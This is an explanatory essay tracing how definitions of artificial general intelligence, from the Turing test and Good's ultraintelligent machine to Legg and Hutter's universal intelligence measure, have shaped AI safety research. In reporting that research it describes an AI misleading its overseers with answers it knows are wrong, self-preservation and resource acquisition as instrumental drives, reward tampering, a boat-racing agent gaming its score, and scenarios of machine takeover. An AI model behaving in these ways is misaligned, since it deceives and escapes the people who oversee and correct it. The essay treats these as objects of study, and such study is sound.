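# How changing definitions of general intelligence have shaped AI safety research, 1950 to 2026

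## What a definition of general intelligence can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above some human level. People have never agreed on how broad the ability must be or which human level it must reach. Since 1950 researchers, companies and governments have proposed, roughly in this order, that a machine would qualify if it could pass for a human in conversation, achieve goals in any environment, do most paid work, match people across a range of mental abilities, or earn a set profit. A machine could meet one of these definitions and not another. For example, a trading program might earn the profit but be unable to hold a conversation, and a convincing chatbot might be useless at most jobs.

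AI safety research, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has developed alongside these definitions. Much of it concerns misuse and misalignment. Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker getting a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is an AI system acting against its developers' intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that confidently states answers it knows are wrong, which human overseers check without detecting the errors. The plan limits misalignment to harm that a system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of "knowing". If an agent overloads a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, the plan counts that as a mistake rather than misalignment.

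Much of the worry about AGI is about what might come after it. If people can build a machine at about their own level, that machine might build a better one, and so on. The result is usually called superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat that wording and call it tentative. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* had used the best human brains as the comparison and listed social skills and general wisdom among the fields to compare.

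### Operational definitions

An operational definition comes with an observable test for whether something meets it. For example, "tall" has no such test until it is defined as "over 190 centimetres, barefoot".

The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts how he illustrated the lesson in 1927 with the example of length. A ruler can measure a table, but the distance to the moon has to be measured by timing light there and back. Bridgman thought that these were, strictly, two concepts sharing a name. He accepted the shared name only if both procedures gave the same number, within experimental error, wherever both could be carried out. Philosophers have since given up operationalism as a complete theory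 of meaning, but his condition is still a useful test of whether one word should cover two kinds of measurement.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that rank systems by level and breadth of ability, compare a profile of mental abilities with a person's, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions the result was indeterminate, because evidence that machines had replaced workers was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems are out of date,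 but the variation across definitions is still of interest.

Aguilera Briones also argues that better systems alone will not end the disagreement, because each definition reflects a judgement about what is worth counting. That is probably too strong, since a machine that passed every proposed test would leave much less to argue about. The choice of definition matters most while machines pass some of the tests and fail others.

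Definitions vary partly because people have wanted them for different purposes. Müller and Bostrom needed one for a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a definition based on behaviour. They avoided "human-level" because the phrase provoked resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" because it would have tied the survey to one camp. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still wrote back unable to say what a typical human is. In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should perhaps also have explained whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

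In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure core mental abilities that well-educated people frequently have, leaving out specialised, economically valuable know-how. They call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI. A system could presumably meet their definition and still fall short of HLMI because it lacked the training that most professions require.

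### What the definitions vary on

In September 2026, just after OpenAI had suggested that AGI might have arrived, Musser distinguished the breadth of a system's abilities from their level in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it does arithmetic better than any person alive and does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learned to predict the next word of a text, were general because they would attempt a translation, a poem or a legal question, but they were weak and did most of it badly. Musser complains that people have lately confused breadth with level, so that "general" has come to suggest "superhuman".

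Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Some authors treat it as a choice between two categories, narrow and general. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", has one column for each. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this approach. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades breadth in steps.

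Level is how well the system does those tasks, nearly always compared with people, and the result depends heavily on which people. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so they would judge its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating half of the humans therefore means different things in the two papers. In organic chemistry, for example, it is much easier to outperform half of the adults in such a sample than half of all chemists.

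A system's breadth and level of ability matter for safety, both separately and in combination. Morris and colleagues point out that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous. A single overall grade would not show this imbalance.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. Morris and colleagues give it a separate scale, because the people who deploy a capable system can decide how much freedom to give it. They list risks for each level of autonomy. A model that people only consult brings over-trust and targeted manipulation, while misalignment enters their table only with fully autonomous agents. That looks too late, since the misleading answers in the example from Shah and colleagues require no autonomy. Other definitions require AGI to be autonomous, as OpenAI's 2018 Charter did with the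 words "highly autonomous systems". This requirement makes the machine's unsupervised behavior a safety question from the outset, whereas an AGI defined without it might do nothing until instructed.

The remaining choice is whether to define general intelligence by inner processes or by outcomes. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Since there is no agreed test for that, Morris and colleagues set it aside and adopt the principle "capabilities, not processes", which judges a system by what it can accomplish, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do. This principle is hard to apply consistently. Their top grade is for systems that outperform every human, as a calculator does at arithmetic, yet they classify calculator software as "No AI", evidently because of the kind of thing it is. Process also matters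 to Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed. He objects to current models partly because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet to reach their level of ability.

Outcomes are easier to test, which is a large part of their appeal, but two systems can produce the same results on a test and behave differently elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues' framework covers what a system can do and leaves out its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well its behaviour accords with human values. They call the study of propensities critical but leave it to other work. A machine could therefore outscore 99 percent of people on every ability they list, and those scores would not show whether it was misaligned.

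### Three routes into safety research

A definition can affect safety research by giving researchers a model of the system they are trying to make safe. Many of them work on machines that do not exist yet, so they have to imagine one. Someone who imagines an agent pursuing a goal in any environment will worry about what the goal is and whether the agent would let people switch it off. Someone who imagines programs doing most paid jobs is more likely to think about lost wages, or about who checks the work once there is too much of it for people to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI", a common official term for systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its two topics under malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control. The term suits that range of topics,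 though a report written for governments may well have had other reasons to cover crime and jobs.

A definition can also determine what people measure and forecast. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems on each, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and plot where each system falls in the human range. Their list showed them large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), though a different list would have revealed other gaps. They are now working with academics to build tests for these four faculties.

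Forecasts are at least as sensitive to wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for a fifty percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Forecasters have moved their dates much earlier since then, but a 69-year gap within one survey is hard to explain except by the wording of the question. Such forecasts also influence research. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers can easily add to current training methods, even though some slower approaches might offer firmer guarantees.

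Finally, a definition can change duties and payments. Some contracts have an AGI clause that changes the parties' rights or payments when someone declares or verifies AGI, so both sides have a stake in the wording. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that whoever sets the working definition determines when anyone can announce that AGI has arrived, and that this timing can affect company valuations, regulation and public research priorities. AI developers' own safety policies mostly use specific dangerous abilities, rather than AGI, as the trigger for extra safeguards. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this, because a system well short of AGI could still do great damage in areas such as cybersecurity or biology. Setting a threshold for an ability also creates research, since someone has to build the test that shows whether a model has crossed it.

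None of these routes affects all safety research. Aguilera Briones grants that alignment research on how systems actually behave proceeds without the label "AGI". A researcher doesn't need a definition of AGI to find out whether a model lies to its users.

### What counts as evidence

Definitions of general intelligence and research agendas (published or funded lists of problems that a group sets out to solve) have often changed at around the same time, but the timing alone does not show that the definitions caused the agendas to change. The strongest evidence that they did is a document in which researchers derive the scope of their work from a definition.

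Shah and colleagues come close to the ideal case. They adopt a level from Morris and colleagues, "Exceptional AGI", which means matching or exceeding the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only abilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the standard training method, in which a program adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors. From these two premises they conclude that their plan covers conversational systems, agents, reasoning and some aspects of AI improving itself. They leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The next level up in the same scheme is superintelligence, so choosing that level would have brought its risks within the plan's scope.

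Still, the definition only partly explains the paper's scope. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them, and they leave out harms that arise from many actors together because a developer can do little about those alone. They also assume that AI will advance without sudden large jumps, which is a separate reason they can postpone planning for much stronger systems. The paper argues from definition to scope, but the team could have decided what to study first and then picked the level that fitted. Either way, readers can examine that step in the argument.

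When a definition and an agenda merely change together, there is no such step to inspect, and new technology, money or staff may explain both changes. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries revised a list of priorities first drawn up in 2025. They made societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for AI failures and misuse, a fourth main area of research, and they added a companion report on autonomous agents. They give three reasons for the changes: incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown so much that prevention alone was clearly not enough, models anyone can download had come within 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones, and companies had begun deploying agents in large numbers. A new definition of AGI is not among their reasons, though a reader could easily assume it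 was, because people were arguing loudly about AGI that year.

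## Passing for a human: the Turing test and the first warnings, from 1950

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the players' sex doesn't matter, and the interrogator has to tell the human from the machine.

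The answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but the questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for this game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

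To pass as human in Turing's game, a machine that is better than people at something has to hide it, so a pass doesn't show whether the machine is at the human level or far above it. Turing admitted that a machine might also do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail because it thinks so differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

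Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a more personal version of the game, points out that these figures were part of his prediction, not the criterion for passing. Contest organisers have nevertheless used them as a pass mark.

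The game doesn't test most of what safety researchers now worry about. The interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a machine can pass without showing that it could run a business or break into a computer network. The machine needs no autonomy, since it only answers questions. The interrogator sees it pursue only the aim its builders gave it, to be taken for a person, and learns nothing about what else it might pursue if it had the chance.

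### The first warnings of machine takeover

Turing did expect machines to take over, but his reasons did not come from the imitation game. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who destroyed their machines for fear of being replaced. In the imitation game, the machine talks only to an interrogator and its lifespan is irrelevant.

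The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, turned this kind of worry into an argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Where Turing's machine has to blend in with people, Good's has to beat the best of them at everything. His argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" follows from the definition:

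1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. If people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors, leaving human intelligence far behind.

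In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the assumptions behind this argument. One is that intelligence can be compared between very different systems, which some people deny. The argument also shows only what the machines could do. For an explosion to happen, each machine has to use its ability, and Chalmers lists three kinds of "defeater" that might prevent this: disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention. Good's steps also begin with a machine that already exists, so Chalmers adds earlier premises, including that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will arrive, perhaps by copying the workings of the brain, and that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.

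Step 5 has another gap because a sequence of ever better machines may not get very far. Suppose the first machine is 10 points above its human designers on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches 20 points above the designers. Whether there would be an explosion depends on how quickly the gains shrink, if they shrink at all, and the definition isn't enough to determine that.

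Good began his summary by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also saw the danger. In his best-known line, he called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the line without this proviso. Good had already written in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is close to what researchers now call alignment.

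According to Chalmers, Good's 1965 article was largely unappreciated at the time, and most of the later discussion took place outside universities. In a 1993 essay, copied in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science fiction writer took up Good's definition but objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. The Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built its programme on Good's work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's 1965 proposal and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and treated the returns on reinvested intelligence, roughly the problem of shrinking gains described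 above, as an open research question. These documents do show a definition shaping the institute's agenda, though it was Good's rather than Turing's.

### Mistaking programs for people

The Turing test drew attention to more modest risks. People may think a program understands more than it does, or take it for a person, and someone may exploit either mistake.

The classic case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched for key words in what the user typed and put them into stock replies, so a remark about the user's mother might prompt a request to hear more about the family. People confided in the program even though it had no model of what a mother was, and this disturbed Weizenbaum. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while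 she used it. Some psychiatrists thought that similar programs might treat patients.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as therapy, even if computers can do them. This is a kind of safety argument, though it has little to do with the machine's intelligence. Researchers still call the tendency to read human qualities into simple programs the ELIZA effect. The effect is also a problem for the Turing test, since a machine might pass because its judges are gullible.

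Contests gave programmers a reason to exploit that. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges. The organisers gave smaller prizes every year but never awarded the grand prize, which was meant for a program that passed robustly. The competition ended in 2020.

The idea of the test had a more practical use in security, where websites set puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call the CAPTCHA a "reverse Turing test" because a machine does the interrogating.

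The Turing test also influenced law. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing red flag" law, named after Turing and the Victorian rule that someone carrying a red flag must walk ahead of a motor vehicle. It would require designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and the systems to identify themselves. California passed a narrower law in 2018, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. None of these rules depends on whether a machine has passed the Turing test, and legislators had plenty of reasons of their own, including the fake accounts that had appeared around the 2016 US election.

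### When machines passed

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. It had convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 percent from Turing's forecast.

Critics objected to the pass mark and to the program's persona. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad English and ignorance. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it could not choose right now. The critics were right that fooling a third of the judges is well short of being indistinguishable from a person, and that the program mostly avoided the open-ended questioning that was supposed to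 make the game hard.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported a much stronger result. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), has the full details. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine 50 percent of the time.

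Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human at these rates:

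| System | Overall | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real humans in both groups, which is more than Turing's criterion requires. Because the typical game was short, at about eight messages, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which 205 people played 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which also passed.

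In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own persona. After 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they gave that reason. The experiment is small, so its margin of error just about allows for judges who are right two times in three. A small sample also makes passing easier when a pass means finding no significant difference from chance.

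Other formats give more mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups and judged one another, and people sometimes took the models for humans. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting closer to passing for human, based on 72,191 tests of conversation and other tasks, such as captioning images and estimating colours.

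### Why passing changed so little

In 1950 a machine that could pass the Turing test would have seemed astonishing, but by the time one did, it had little effect on what safety researchers worked on. One reason is that the test is not much use for judging how dangerous a model is. In the table, GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s, even though it could write working software, and a paragraph of instructions about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

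The interrogators' questions help explain this. Jones and Bergen found that 61 percent of games included small talk, while only 12 percent included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that a player was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

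The result also came late, because by 2025 the leading developers' safety policies already focused on specific dangerous abilities, and researchers in Good's tradition had never been waiting for a machine to pass the test. About two weeks after Jones and Bergen posted their preprint, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its safety framework tracked, saying it would handle the risk through other policies. There is no sign that the two events were connected.

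The best argument that passing mattered concerns fraud and manipulation. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of whether a model can make people falsely believe it is a person. They warn that criminals could use this ability for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models. But the experimenters told the models to lie, so in the terms used here, the result is evidence about misuse and provides little evidence about misalignment.

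Research on these harms mostly measures them directly. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of recipients clicked a link in personalised phishing emails that AI had written and sent. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary spam. The AI did not have to hold a conversation to get these clicks. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a person or GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had some personal information about its opponent. About three quarters of GPT-4's opponents correctly guessed that they were facing an AI. Passing for human probably matters most in frauds that depend entirely on a false identity, such as a caller posing as a relative in trouble.

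## Achieving goals in any environment, 1997 to 2018

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on nanotechnology. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. He didn't mind whether they were conscious, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

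Gubrud thought that relying on people had always limited how fast countries could arm. People get tired, make mistakes and go home, and they resist being forced into senseless wars. A government with a fully automated war machine would face none of these problems. Automated factories could also build more automated factories. If two rivals' factories double in number every month, the country that starts a month late has half as many as its rival until one of them runs out of materials. Each therefore has a strong reason to start early, and perhaps to attack while it is ahead. Gubrud made this argument mainly about molecular factories, which he expected to double much faster than ordinary ones, but he thought AI alone could lead to essentially the same arms race.

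His remedies were a treaty against weapons in orbit, more nuclear disarmament, and agreements that would let countries monitor each other's territory. He had read Vinge on machines escaping human control and found the idea frightening, but he thought it would be worse if hostile states divided the technology between them. In his paper, the danger comes from governments, and the machines' own goals hardly matter.

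AI researchers arrived at the term independently of Gubrud. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) instead credits the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, who contributed to Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

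Goertzel objected to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, because Searle had already given it a different meaning and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built existing systems. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, or general intelligence, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Voss and Jovanović stress the contrast with "narrow AI", in which a programmer works out how to solve one problem and the machine only carries out the solution.

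The book came out in 2007, and its editors defined AGI "loosely speaking", as *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI a Very Short History* (2024) quotes them, as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one didn't mention industry or war, and for the next decade most research on AGI safety was about the machine itself rather than the countries racing to build it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) later returned to the arms race, in work for RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

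### Scoring an agent in every environment

"Reasonable" and "a variety" are too vague to calculate with. Legg went on to study under Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist with a mathematical theory of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. In most of them, an individual succeeds or fails at something while dealing with surroundings it doesn't fully know in advance. They condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

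An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a program, a dog or a person pushing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze or a game of chess. The tester has to convey the goal without assuming that the agent understands language. Legg and Hutter did this with rewards, as animal trainers do. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how good its situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward can be for anything. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

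Their universal intelligence measure combines an agent's results in all environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or strictly the rule by which it picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
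- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and an agent that usually tries simple patterns first will score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

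Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist collects the full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist collects 0.6 everywhere:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

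The generalist wins narrowly. If it collected 0.55 everywhere, it would score about 0.48 and lose to the specialist in A, because environment A has more than half of the total weight. A specialist in C would score only 0.125. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to explain the low score of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It did superbly in one fairly complex environment but would have been useless in the others. Even if only the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would need its programmers' help, whereas Kasparov would still be a formidable player. Legg and Hutter argue that even a very simple program, which records the action that has earned the most reward after each observation, would outscore Deep Blue.

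The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem, because a short translation program can convert one reasonable language into another. But translation can add a few bits to an environment's complexity, and each added bit halves its weight. If a different language made A the 3-bit environment and C the 1-bit one, the score of the specialist in A would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an unnatural enough language can push even the ideal agent's score close to the minimum.

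Legg and Hutter's measure does not specify a human-level score. They wondered whether people would score especially well, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. The formula can in principle rank any two agents, but anyone who wanted a threshold for AGI had to add a comparison with people.

### The ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had described it in 2000, and he and Legg later derived their measure from it. AIXI would choose each action as follows:

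1. Consider every computable environment that fits everything observed so far.
2. Give the simpler ones more weight, using the same 2^(−K(μ)) as above.
3. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on what happens later, work out the reward to expect on average across those environments.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and start again.

Nobody can build AIXI because nobody can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces some result requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a day or a year, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Nobody can compute the value of Υ for an ordinary agent, for the same reason. Even if someone supplied all the complexities, step 3 would take an impossible amount of calculation.

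Hutter designed a version of AIXI with limited time and memory that would be more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits, but far too slow to be practical. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a more practical program called MC-AIXI-CTW, which considers a restricted class of environments and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the measure into a usable test by running agents in a random sample of short programs. Neither became a standard tool for evaluating AI systems. Legg and Hutter's work influenced safety research mainly through its picture of a single agent that pursues a goal and disregards everything else.

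### How a goal-achieving machine can go wrong

*Universal Intelligence* is about measuring intelligence, not safety. But researchers who pictured advanced AI as an agent that achieves goals in any environment found a series of safety problems, most of which correspond to a feature of the paper's formula. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys these problems.

The formula doesn't restrict what the rewards are for. An environment might reward curing diseases or making paperclips, and an agent gets the same credit for doing either equally well. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the general point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One caveat is that a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent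 machine that makes paperclips won't necessarily come to see its goal as pointless.

If intelligence means skill at achieving goals, the orthogonality thesis is almost true by definition. People who consider moral insight part of intelligence can reject it, but they would then need another word for the paperclip machine's abilities, which would be just as dangerous. A more serious limitation is that the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, not whether the methods people use to build AI are likely to produce a mind with a bad goal.

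Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, which he called instrumental convergence. He was building on Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper from the first conference on AGI. A machine whose only goal is to win chess games can win more of them if it has more computers, and it can't win any after someone switches it off. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to cure diseases. Everitt and colleagues list the usual intermediate goals as self-improvement, self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" matters here because an agent that can only play chess can't get more computers, even if they would help it win.

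Omohundro based his argument on the economic theory of rational choice, in which an agent acts to get as much as possible of whatever it values, and didn't use the universal intelligence measure. But his argument concerned the machines that AGI researchers hoped to build. In a talk at the same conference, he applied it to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed there. He called the tendencies drives because, as he wrote in the abstract, they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". There are still exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent might choose to change its goals so that it always kept its promises, since others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

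Tampering with reward is possible because V counts whatever reward arrives, however the agent got it. A student who breaks into the school's computer and changes a grade has the same transcript as one who studied. Similarly, an agent that took control of its reward signal could send itself the maximum for ever. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this possibility in 2011. A less drastic failure occurred in 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program to race boats in a video game. It went round in circles, crashing into obstacles, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The program hadn't tampered with the score, but its designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to finish the race.

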